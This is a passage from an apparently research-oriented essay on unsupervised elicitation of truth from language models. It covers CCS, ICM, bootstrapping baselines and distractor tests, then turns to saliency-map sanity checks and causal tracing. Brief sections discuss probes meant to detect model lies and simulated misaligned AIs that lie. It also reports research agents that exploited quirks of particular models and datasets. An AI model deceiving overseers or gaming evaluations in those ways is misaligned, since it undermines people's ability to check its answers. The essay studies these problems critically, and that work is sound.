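The method also turned out to need a lot of computation. Computing P takes one run of the model for every example labelled so far, so the total grows with the square of the number of examples. The first version of the ICM paper reported two to four forward passes (runs of the model) per example. The revised version gives the same figures but calls them iterations, each of which can involve dozens of runs. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end chips.

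They then built simpler methods from ICM's parts, without mutual predictability. The simplest puts a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, which shows the model the format of the task but nothing about the right answers. On Alpaca, one such example brought accuracy to within a point of that achieved with correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 and 13 points, respectively, over asking directly.

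On GSM8K, the model reached only about 61% with random labels, compared with 68% with correct ones. Bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples unaided and those labels go into the prompt for labeling more, closed much of this gap. Rounds after the second added a point or two at most. Labeling 1,000 examples this way took about 40 minutes. An even simpler method was to ask the model directly, resolve contradictions among its answers in favor of the most confident one, and fine-tune on the result. On Alpaca and GSM8K, this almost matched training on correct labels.

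These baselines also explain why the control with random errors was less informative than it seemed. It showed that the model learns more from ICM's labels than from equally accurate labels with random errors. But the errors in a model's own guesses also fit patterns the model has already learned, and those guesses are far easier to produce.

The original prompts ended with a space, which complicates the comparison. Llama models normally treat the space before a word as part of the word, so when a prompt already ends in a space, they tend to continue it with a number. Given "The capital of France is" plus a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres from Spain. Removing the space improved direct answers slightly and prompts with random labels by more. It might have improved ICM too, but Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't get ICM to run reliably, so they compared their results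 on the corrected prompts with ICM's published scores on the original ones. The comparison may therefore slightly overstate how close the baselines come to ICM.

The other flaw affects ICM's most impressive result, on TruthfulQA. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen and colleagues, describes the consistency rule for this dataset as a ban on labelling two different answers to one question as correct. Shrivastava and colleagues describe a stronger rule, under which two answers must get the same label if their correct labels match, and different labels if they don't. Applying this rule requires the correct labels. Suppose a question has four wrong answers, and the model is sure that one is wrong but has no idea about the others. Judging them separately, it would label about two and a half correctly on average. Under the stronger rule, all four must get the same label, so it would label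 all of them correctly.

The choice of sign in CCS leaked one bit per test set, whereas this rule leaks one bit for every answer after the first to each question. This leak affects the final score only indirectly, by improving the training labels. It probably doesn't account for most of the result, since removing the rule made only a moderate difference in the ICM team's own test.

Another comparison casts doubt on the idea that ICM reaches a ceiling. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples as the ICM experiments used, and training on all of them raised accuracy by about 10 points. The low-compute unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing from the larger sets, and some fell to 50–55%. Nobody seems to have tested whether ICM would gain. Similarly, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, rewards a model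 derives from its own outputs are useful on small datasets but have limits at scale.

ICM's reported accuracies may well be right, but its search now deserves less credit for them, as happened with the CCS loss function when PCA nearly matched it. In that respect, ICM is a fragile finding by the definition used here, though the verdict is less settled than for CCS because the strongest critics never managed a full run. Shrivastava and colleagues don't claim that their baselines solve the problem either. All their tests used balanced data with clear right answers and nothing more prominent than truth. They expected the simple methods to fail where a widespread human belief is consistent but wrong.

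### Why guessing in rounds works

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical paper that explains why such different methods get similar results. It treats ICM and bootstrapping as ways of finding the set of answers with the highest joint probability under a pretrained model. ICM scores each answer given all the others. The paper's own version scores each answer given only the earlier ones, and bootstrapping approximates this second method. Tianyi Qiu also worked on the January replication, and coauthor Shi Feng worked on ICM.

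In their example, a hypothetical model gives a 30% probability to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. It splits the other 70% equally between the four combinations of mustard or "other" on burgers with ketchup or "other" on chips. For burgers alone, mustard is more likely (35%) than mayonnaise (30%). For both foods together, mayonnaise on both (30%) is more likely than any other combination (17.5% each), so considering the answers jointly changes which ones rank higher.

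Whether it has improved them depends on the model. Qiu and colleagues prove that the accuracy guarantee is best when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that produces the correct answers. (The proof assumes that some labels are available, and they offer only a conjecture for the case with none.) If the training text contains a popular and internally consistent mistake, the most probable set of answers may include it, so Levinstein and Herrmann's objection about popular belief also applies here. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm also collapsed when it optimised too hard, and they relied partly on stopping early, the remedy Shrivastava and colleagues had ruled out for a method without labels.

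### Three harder tests

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues, largely the same team as in January, compared prompting methods with CCS, PCA and other probes under less favourable conditions, on three kinds of problem. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it needed much less compute, so these results apply to ICM only by analogy.

The first problem arises when the data contains a feature more prominent than truth. Each GSM8K question came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the team instead changed the punctuation of one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. When it changed the tense, most lost 2 points or less.

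The methods did worse with more natural distractors. When the prompt asked whether political statements from a fact-checking site were factually correct, almost every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions were combinations of many PCA directions. On online comments, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but nearly every method, including those combinations, mostly detected whether it was toxic. Only bootstrapping did better.

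The second problem was unbalanced data. When people look for rare failures, nearly all their examples are harmless, which should cause trouble for CCS. If every proposed answer in the training set is wrong, every "Yes" half of a contrast pair is false and every "No" half is true. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. Yet CCS and PCA did at least as well with only wrong maths solutions as with balanced data. With only correct solutions they did much worse, as expected. Canavan and colleagues call the result for wrong solutions surprising and don't explain it.

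They also used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger got an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.67 on the 8-billion one. Even the higher score needs caution, because the dataset has a hidden clue of the type the study warns about. A weaker AI model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a detector could do quite well by recognising the weaker model's commands.

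The third problem was questions with no right answer. The team mixed maths solutions with political opinions, hoping that a method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

where the two kinds of question have equal weight. If half the maths solutions score 1, the other half score −1 and every opinion scores 0, the result is 100%. If the opinions are also split between 1 and −1, it is 50%. If every opinion scores 3, it falls to 18%, because the method is mainly separating politics from maths. No unsupervised method reached 60%, and neither did the probe trained on easy questions. CCS failed in the last of these ways. In a summary, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, report that bootstrapping ended up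 marking every liberal opinion as correct.

No method did well on all three problems. The mixture of maths and politics is artificial, as the team acknowledges, but the political statements are much closer to real use than "Banana" and "Shed" were. The team's main worry is that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct answers to check against.

### What the second round took from the first

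The papers' own citations show which of these tools came from work on CCS:

| Tool used in 2026 | Where it came from | Part of the CCS follow-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Professor who backs a random answer | Farquhar and colleagues' test with Alice | Yes |
| Random probes | Mallen and colleagues, after Roger | Yes |
| Cluster normalisation | Laurito and colleagues | Yes |
| PCA on contrast pairs | The CCS paper itself | No |
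| Prompts with random labels | Research on prompting by Min and colleagues (2022) | No |
| Bootstrapping | Older research on self-training | No |
| Training on number comparisons | Marks and Tegmark | No |
| Unbalanced and unanswerable datasets | New in 2026 | No |

An outside group tested cluster normalisation and found that it barely helped on the professor test. The random probes and the professor test were more useful, and both came from checks, which fits the pattern among the earlier products.

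However, the baselines that most weakened the case for ICM did not come from work on CCS. Min and colleagues had shown in 2022 that random labels in a prompt can help, and anyone who knew that work could have tried the same test on ICM. Any link to CCS is less direct. Roger's experience with random probes may have made the team quicker to ask how a random version of ICM would score. That's plausible, but the influence would then have come more from one researcher's memory than from a shared body of methods.

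In the January study, Shrivastava and colleagues also tested a probe based on ICM's idea of mutual predictability, and it did about as well as CCS. They explain that in a probe, mutual predictability rewards scores far from the dividing line, much like the confidence term in the CCS loss. The first round had shown how much that term contributed.

### Was the second correction faster?

One reading of this history is that researchers caught the weakness sooner because they already had the tools. The other is that they repeated an error they had already paid for. Dates give the first reading less support than one might expect:

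| Step | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | December 2022 | June 2025 |
| Simpler methods account for much of the accuracy | By May 2023 (5 months) | January 2026 (7 months) |
| Tests with planted distractors | December 2023 (12 months) | February 2026 (8 months) |

The distractor tests came four months sooner in the second round than in the first, but the simpler methods came about two months later. The four-month difference depends on what counts as a distractor test, because Levinstein and Herrmann had already found a natural distractor, the word "not", about six months after the CCS paper. Farquhar and colleagues also had to work out a theory that Canavan and colleagues could take for granted. With only one case in each round, neither difference means much.

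The second correction was broader, though. In the first round, several groups took a year to establish that simple methods do well, that methods pick up prominent features instead of the intended one, and that the problem isn't specific to CCS. In the second, one small team covered all of this in papers published over about a month, and released datasets for testing the next method. The earlier work probably helped. The team's distractor experiment needed little explanation because readers already knew why it mattered.

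The ICM paper supports both readings. It includes CCS as a comparison, tests each part of its own score and deliberately reports a failure, and the CCS debate had given people reasons to do all three. But it has no baseline with random labels and no competing feature, and label information leaked into an evaluation of a method that was supposed to use none. Two of the authors had been close to the first round, and they thank Roger for feedback. The lesson to doubt the consistency rule carried over, but the more general lesson, to check first how well something trivial does, apparently didn't.

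Wen and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to either critique. Wen's next project was on a related problem, training a strong model with only a weaker one's supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Liang Qiu and colleagues had AI agents propose and test the methods. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the team tried the agents' best method in Anthropic's production training and found no significant improvement, which they attributed to the agents' tendency to exploit quirks of particular models and datasets. In this case, the researchers who had made the claim ran the disappointing check themselves.

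Other researchers have continued to extend ICM. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies it to moral judgements. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses it to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as Republicans or Nigerians. With ICM labels in the prompt, a Llama model predicted the majority answers of 13 countries with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% with correct labels. For three US political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. The method ran on six models, which is some evidence that the collapse in January isn't inevitable. On the smallest model, however, it made predictions worse than using no examples on three of four datasets.

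ICM found labels that fit what Republicans think and other labels that fit what Democrats think, so a model evidently contains several coherent sets of opinions. Farquhar and colleagues had suspected this but failed to show it with CCS. Naming the group in the prompt made ICM's task easier, but it's hard to see why coherence alone would pick out the truth from among such sets, as originally hoped.

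Mahbub and colleagues published in June 2026, five months after the replication. They include the control with random errors, which scored about 8 points lower than ICM on the two opinion surveys. They don't include random labels or bootstrapping, and they cite neither of the 2026 critiques. They did have contact with people involved in the earlier work, since Feng co-wrote the ICM paper and the acknowledgements thank Tianyi Qiu, who helped write the January critique.

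## Testimony and priority: what the follow-up cost and whether its lessons were new

A sceptic can accept that work on CCS produced useful results and still deny that CCS was a productive error. The follow-up may have taken more time and effort than those results were worth, or researchers may already have learned the same lessons from older work. Nobody measured the time and effort, so the evidence is mostly what the people involved wrote about it in 2023 and 2024.

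### What the people involved reported

The fullest account comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who were excited about CCS, especially because it needed no labels. Labelling what a model knows is hard, they say, because people easily confuse what they know themselves, what they think the model knows and what it actually knows. They wanted to build a deception detector that would use CCS to find out what a model knows and flag any differences from what it says. They report that they "spent a lot of time" trying to make CCS work well enough for this. Such a detector depends on CCS being right when the model's statement is false. If the probe tracks "Banana" or Alice's opinion instead of what the model knows, the detector will flag honest answers and miss lies.

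The team's pessimistic credences, more than 95% for CCS and 70% for the wider family of methods, came from a poll of five of the paper's six authors. The five had worked on the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent researchers would be. By the team's account, a large effort mainly removed a hope that CCS had raised. They wrote that they had "basically returned" to their earlier beliefs about eliciting latent knowledge, that partial solutions are hard but possible and that a full one is somewhere between very difficult and close to impossible.

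EleutherAI had a similar experience with VINC-S. So at least two groups ran substantial projects to improve or apply CCS and were disappointed.

CCS may have attracted many more people. A LessWrong moderator who selected the DeepMind post for wider promotion wrote that people had frequently described CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in practical alignment research. The moderator also knew of "dozens of people" who had wanted to start research in this direction in the previous year or two.

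In the comments on the January 2024 review, one person argued that many people had dramatically overrated the results, misunderstood what Burns and colleagues did and why it worked, and expected it to work in cases where it doesn't. Another commenter suggested three reasons for the paper's popularity: the problem of eliciting latent knowledge was still new and exciting, research on the insides of models was in fashion, and the method turned "truth" into a formula, which appealed to people who hoped that the study of human rationality would also help with AI.

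One person objected that other popular alignment results had been overrated just as badly. The next person to reply agreed, but thought the misconceptions about CCS had done more lasting harm, probably because the ideas behind it were good. The critic who had called the CCS results overrated also thought those ideas got far more attention than they would have without the inflated results. If so, the error helped publicize the ideas, though people came to them with wrong beliefs about how well the method worked.

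### How much time this adds up to

None of these people counted hours. The moderator's remark is about people who wanted to start, some of whom may never have done so. It is compatible with six years of work, if 24 people (the fewest that could be called dozens) each spent three months on CCS, or with 48 days, if each spent two days reading about it before moving on. It also gives no indication of what they would have done instead.

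Forum links are a rough measure of attention, but they suggest that there was much more talk about CCS than published research on it. Excluding comments and duplicates, the page for Burns's companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, lists 18 later posts that link to it. Eleven of them appeared by 20 April 2023, about four months after Burns's. Judging by their titles, only about five of the 18 are research on CCS or something close to it. The others include an interview, news round-ups and general arguments about the state of the field. Abandoned projects wouldn't appear in this list, and they could account for much of the wasted time.

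Readers didn't turn against the work once the problems were known. Burns's companion post ranked 50th out of 168 eligible posts in LessWrong's annual vote on the best posts of an earlier year. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* appeared in February 2024, less than two months after the DeepMind critique. The post was more careful than the paper, so its ranking is weak evidence about what voters thought of CCS itself.

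### Was it worth trying?

Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who posts as LawrenceC, defends the attempt in a January 2024 review under Burns's companion post. He had expected CCS to fail and was pleasantly surprised. He argues that somebody should try the obvious approach even if it looks doomed, because it may work, and if it fails, the way it fails can be informative.

This is a good defence of the original paper, which was one project by four people. It is less convincing for the extensions. A failure is informative only if researchers can tell what caused it, and a team that applies a method nobody has properly checked often can't. When the DeepMind team's experiment on political beliefs failed, for example, there were so many possible explanations that most of those polled still gave the hypothesis behind it a probability of 90 to 95%, and one gave it 75%. They were less confident in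 the hypothesis than before, but not by enough to settle whether it was true. The "Banana" experiment was far more informative because the researchers had planted the feature and knew what to look for.

In a comment in *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*, Chan also names self-deception as one of the biggest problems in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Researchers think they have found something profound when they have misread the evidence. That is a reason to check findings early, and checking CCS early would have taken little effort. On Chinchilla, the main model in the DeepMind experiments, k-means did about as well as CCS, often with a higher average and always with less variation between runs. K-means is decades old and takes minutes to run on stored activations.

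The DeepMind critique probably stopped some of the dozens of people the moderator mentioned from starting a doomed project. They were at risk only because CCS existed, so the time they saved reduces the time lost to the fragile finding. Counting it as a benefit of CCS as well would count it twice. The critique's benefits are what people learned from it about other methods.

On the other hand, the people who followed CCS were working on a subject that remained active. In 2026 Anthropic still presented unsupervised elicitation as one of two main ways to get truthful answers on tasks beyond human ability. The other is to train models on easy tasks and hope that the training carries over to hard ones. Anthropic expects most methods of both kinds to run into the same difficulties, so a researcher who had avoided CCS in 2023 and worked on the alternative might not have done much better. Farquhar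 and colleagues also said they would be excited about more work on the questions CCS raised, though they disagreed about how tractable those questions were.

### What the 2021 report had already said

Farquhar and colleagues point out that Christiano and colleagues had warned, a year before CCS, that a bad reporter can learn to look consistent. Readers of that warning knew that consistency might help but would probably not be enough in the worst case, where researchers can't count on the model having a convenient structure. Burns explicitly set that case aside and hoped to exploit whatever useful structure real models have.

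The 2021 report therefore anticipated the objection in principle but didn't predict how CCS would fail. Its bad reporter, the human simulator, is sophisticated, whereas CCS failed in a much simpler way in the "Banana" experiment. Farquhar and colleagues describe such failures as practical problems that arise well before the worst case. This was new to people who expected consistency checks to fail only with very capable models.

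Farquhar and colleagues also extended the worry about human simulators. Burns had a plan, based on a suggestion by Beth Barnes, for telling a model's own beliefs apart from its picture of human opinion. On questions too hard for any person, the probe for human opinion should give answers near 50%, while the probe for the model's beliefs should be confident. Farquhar and colleagues replied that an advanced system may also represent the beliefs of other advanced systems, which would be just as confident. It might even represent a near-copy of itself that is wrong about the question being asked, since imagining that one is wrong is a useful way to reason.

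Burns had considered one such case, a model's simulation of a misaligned AI that lies. He suggested that a liar must keep track of its lies, so they should be easier to predict from the liar's own representations than from the honest system's. A near-copy that is sincerely mistaken has no lies to keep track of, so this test wouldn't expose it. The exchange is more specific than anything in the report's basic picture of two reporters, but both sides were speculating because nobody had a model on which to test their ideas.

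### Control tasks for probes

Outside AI safety, researchers had been worrying about misleading probes for years. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe reads a property from a model's activations or simply learns the task itself. They studied probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, whatever the sentence. These labels mean nothing, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. Their measure of a probe's quality is

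selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe gets 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, while another gets 94% and 65%. The first has a selectivity of 5 points and the second 29, so the second is better evidence about the model even though its accuracy is slightly lower. Hewitt and Liang found that popular neural-network probes had low selectivity, while linear probes were nearly as accurate and much more selective.

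Roger's random-probe baseline rests on the same principle, that a probe's score means little until someone has measured how much of it comes from the probe or the test. A researcher who took this seriously in 2022 would have looked for a comparison of that kind. But Hewitt and Liang's control task would not have exposed the problem with CCS, which never sees labels and so can't memorise random ones. A CCS probe with 95% accuracy on the real answers would get about 52% on random answers to 400 questions, even after the researcher picked the better sign. That would give it an excellent-looking selectivity of 43 points. Roger's test instead showed that untrained probes had high accuracy. Hewitt and Liang had supplied the principle, but someone still had to devise the right control for a method without labels.

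### Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result

The DeepMind theorems have a closer relative in computer vision. Pictures of a toy might differ in the toy's colour, size and position, and researchers wanted models to discover each of these factors separately, without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about the data or the model. Even if the true factors are independent, they can be completely mixed together in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the data.

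A standard example shows why. Let a and b be independent factors, each normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Define two mixtures:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Each mixture also has an average of 0 and a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is

Cov(u, v) = (Var(a) − Var(b))/2 = (1 − 1)/2 = 0

For normally distributed mixtures like these, zero covariance means u and v are independent. Data generated from a and b could equally have come from u and v, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which pair is the real one. If a is colour and b is size, a method could return two blends of colour and size and still fit the data perfectly.

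Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method. There seemed to be no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. CCS later proved sensitive to its random starting weights too.

A reader of the 2019 paper had good reason to be suspicious of CCS, but not to reject it. The paper's theorem shows that unsupervised methods need an extra assumption, and CCS had one, since it looked for a property that obeys the logic of negation. Burns and colleagues could reasonably have thought that this was enough. The 2019 theorem left open whether the assumption was strong enough, and Theorem 1 in the DeepMind follow-up showed that it rules out almost nothing.

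### Annotation artifacts

Researchers had also known for years that datasets contain accidental clues. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied datasets used to test whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers had written the second sentence in each pair, and when asked for a contradiction, they often used words such as "nobody" or "never", which revealed the answer. A simple classifier given only the second sentence got about 67% of the answers right on one dataset and 53% on another, compared with about a third for guessing.

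This anticipates the trouble with Levinstein and Herrmann's labelled probes and the hidden clue in Canavan and colleagues' malware dataset. Any researcher familiar with annotation artifacts should have expected both.

A word like "nobody" misleads a classifier because it predicts the label, whereas "Banana" and "Shed" were unrelated to whether the review was positive. A probe trained with labels is unlikely to rely on them, because it would be right only half the time and training would correct it. CCS trains without labels, so an irrelevant feature can mislead it just by being prominent. People had learned from the work on artifacts to look for clues that correlate with the answer, and the usual checks for those would have found no problem with the "Banana" dataset.

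The lessons of later follow-up to CCS didn't always spread, either. The title of a forum post from August 2023 says that unequal numbers of true and false answers impair CCS and related methods. The post had 6 points when the page for Burns's companion post listed it, while Roger's critique had 164. Canavan and colleagues tested the same problem on new unbalanced datasets in 2026, more than two years after the forum post.

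### What supervised probing would have produced anyway

If CCS had never appeared, researchers would still have trained probes for truth using labels. Azaria and Mitchell posted *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* in April 2023. They trained a small neural network on a model's activations for labelled true and false statements, then tested it on topics it hadn't seen. Average accuracy was 71 to 83%, depending on the model. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this work as a good starting point in ordinary cases, where people can supply reliable labels.

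In June 2023 Li, Patel and colleagues posted *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used labelled examples to find the parts of a model whose activations best predict truth, then shifted those activations in the truthful direction while the model wrote its answer. Of the directions they compared, the difference between the average activations on true and false examples worked best. They also tried a direction found by CCS, so the paper is not clean evidence of what would have happened without CCS. But several of the same people had already used probes in 2022 to find and edit the board position inside a model trained on the game Othello, and it seems likely that they would have gone on to study something like truth without CCS.

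A commenter under Burns's post had made a related point. If a model represents truth simply enough for CCS to find it, a probe trained with labels should find it too, and adding labels could only help. The commenter thought the real question was how simply models represent truth. Burns answered that he hoped to combine enough properties of truth to identify it uniquely, and doubted that human oversight would help much with that. The commenter seems to have been right about questions people can answer, since labelled probes have generally done better. Burns's argument is about questions people can't answer, and neither approach has been convincingly tested on those.

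The table gives a judgement of what would probably have happened to each of the main products without CCS:

| Product | Without CCS | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means probes | Almost certainly the same | The method is old, and work on labelled probes was already heading there |
| LEACE | Very likely the same | Research on erasing concepts was well established by 2020 |
| Quirky models | Probably something similar, perhaps later | Labelled probes need the same kind of test |
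| Random-probe baseline | Only in part | Other work used random directions, but choosing the sign on test data is a problem of methods without labels |
| Distractor tests with irrelevant features | Unlikely in 2023 | Labels largely protect a probe from such features |
| VINC-S, cluster normalisation and CCS-Lib | No | They modify or package CCS |

These judgements are uncertain, particularly for the quirky models, but the pattern is unfavourable to CCS. LEACE, the product that other groups use most, would probably exist without CCS, and the products that clearly depended on CCS have found few outside users. The distractor tests, the theorems behind them and the random-probe baseline are still real contributions, because older work on control tasks, hidden factors and dataset artifacts had not supplied them in a form that people could apply to unsupervised probes.

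The value of these tests depends on whether methods that work without labels become important for supervising systems that know more than people do. If they do, having the tests a few years early could easily justify two disappointing team projects and a good deal of wasted reading. If most progress comes from labelled probes instead, the tests will have few uses. Even their usefulness against ICM is a doubtful point in their favour, because Burns co-wrote the ICM paper too, and it might not exist without CCS.

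On present evidence, CCS is at best a marginal case of a productive error. It led to a few useful tools that probably would not have appeared as soon without it, but nobody has shown that they were worth more than the work it displaced. Asking the dozens of people the moderator mentioned how long they spent on CCS, and what they had planned to do instead, would reduce the uncertainty more than further study of the papers.

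## Case histories: three other machine-learning findings that failed and what followed

CCS dates from December 2022, so people have had little time to adopt the tools that came out of it. Two other fragile findings in machine learning have a longer record. By 2018, researchers were already testing pictures that supposedly show what an image classifier relies on, and classifiers that supposedly resist tampered images. The third case, a method for locating facts inside a language model, is only ten months older than CCS, but a later study tested its central assumption in an unusually direct way.

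### Saliency maps

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an input that drove a model's decision. For a photo classified as "bird", the simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how much the "bird" score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Guided BackProp is a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. GradCAM works from a late layer and marks broader regions. People often chose between such methods by how convincing the pictures looked.

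*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a saliency map's appearance is a poor guide to whether it explains what a network has learned. The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the input, and compares the maps along the way. This removes what the network learned, so a map that explains it should change. The second test shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. For example, if a map of a CT scan looked the same after the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it would not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

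Gradient maps and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided BackProp and its combination with GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the bird in a photo without using a classifier.

Another group of methods, which multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value, gave mixed results. Suppose the image is a white digit on a black background, with black stored as 0. Whatever the weights are, the product is 0 everywhere in the background and usually isn't 0 on the digit, so even a random network produces a map in the shape of the digit. Randomising the weights changes the signs in the map, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the decision. Maps from trained and randomised networks remained similar when Adebayo and colleagues ignored these signs. When they included them, the correlation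 on one large photo classifier fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

#### Objections to the tests

A saliency map can also look the same for trained and untrained networks even when the method that produced it works. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when an image contains only a digit, a trained network should rely on the digit, and an untrained one may respond to it too because the image contains nothing else. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they put two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five categories. Guided BackProp highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photos for a random network, so it passed the test.

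This is good evidence that Guided BackProp depends on the model at least some of the time, but it doesn't show that the method is reliable. Plain gradients also passed the redesigned tests, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests may be too easy to help anyone choose between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the first test can also pass bad methods. A common measure of how similar two maps A and B are includes the factor

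(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For identical maps, the covariance equals both variances and the factor is 1. Now suppose a method ignores the network and draws fresh random noise every time. The covariance is about zero, so the factor is close to zero, and the method appears to be highly sensitive to the model. Gradient maps are quite noisy, which may be part of the reason they did so well.

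The test can also fail good methods. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the lake behind a bird, no later layer can either. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark both before and after the top layers are randomised, which makes the two maps more alike, so the method is more likely to fail. When Binder and colleagues instead hid the regions that each map marked as important and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell, Guided BackProp clearly beat the plain gradient.

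Hiding regions isn't a settled standard either. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven saliency methods on a classifier for breast MRI scans. They hid patches of the scan in the order of importance given by each map and measured how much confidence the classifier kept, so lower scores are better. When they painted the patches black, the best map scored 0.346, barely better than the 0.355 for a random order. When they made the network ignore the patches instead, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The ranking of the methods also changed depending on how the patches were hidden. The classifier was only 57% accurate on three classes, so the ranking may not hold for better models, but because the scores depend on how patches are hidden, they are hard to use to settle the dispute over Guided BackProp.

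#### Uptake of the tests

The randomisation test is still in use, mainly to catch one kind of failure. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* includes it among the basic checks and describes two later versions. One averages the maps over several noisy copies of an image before comparing them, which should reduce the advantage that noise gives a method.

Uptake has been uneven among people who apply saliency maps. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies from 2022 to 2026, none of which tested whether its explanations were faithful to what the model did. Fifty-six checked in some way whether the highlighted area was anatomically plausible, mostly by eye, although the 2018 paper had shown that a plausible-looking map may have little to do with the model. The harm is probably smaller than the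 lack of faithfulness tests might imply, because GradCAM, by far the most common method in these studies, had passed the 2018 tests. But those tests used photo classifiers, so passing them doesn't show that a heatmap explains a particular dental model.

*AgroXAI*, by contrast, describes a plant-disease classifier for several crop species and reports running the randomisation test on 30 images as a routine step. It cautions that passing doesn't show that the saliency map has found the diseased part of a leaf. *AgroVisNet* (2026), also on plant diseases, reports a similar check and adds that many published saliency analyses fail it.

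Nobody seems to have counted how much work relied on maps that fail. Adebayo and colleagues cite one medical use of Guided BackProp, in a system for detecting shadows in ultrasound images, but they don't show that the system worked badly.

#### Random networks as a control for newer tools

The idea of running an explanation tool on a random network has spread well beyond images. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) credits the 2018 paper for the idea and applies it to sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations down into thousands of supposedly interpretable features. In many settings, the features got similar interpretability scores whether the language model was trained or had random weights. When another team ran this comparison on one-layer models in 2023, the trained models scored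 clearly better. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in small models, but it narrowed as the models grew. A control that a tool passes in a small experiment may therefore need repeating at full size.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Their baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. The baselines are only partly random, because the rest of the autoencoder still learns and one version lets the random part move some way from its starting point. Still, scores this close can't show that full training found meaningful features.

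Some researchers now test their own methods on untrained models before publishing. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) introduces a way to find features in single activations and reports results for untrained copies of three models. The method mostly passed, with none of 175 candidate features reaching the cutoff on two of the copies and 11 reaching it on the third.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that seemed to show social emotions in a dead fish, also traces the random-network control to work on probes from 2018 and 2019. Interpretability researchers would therefore probably have adopted it without the dispute over saliency maps, though perhaps less quickly. The paper calls passing such a control "a low bar". Several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well, and comparing that network with a random one doesn't show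 which of them is right.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a language model stores a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again but copies in the activations that a few neighbouring layers had on the clean prompt. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those layers apparently carry the fact. The size of the effect is

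tracing effect = (restored − noisy) / (clean − noisy)

If the probability rose to 0.462, for example, the effect would be 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5, so the copied activations would have restored half of the probability that the noise had removed.

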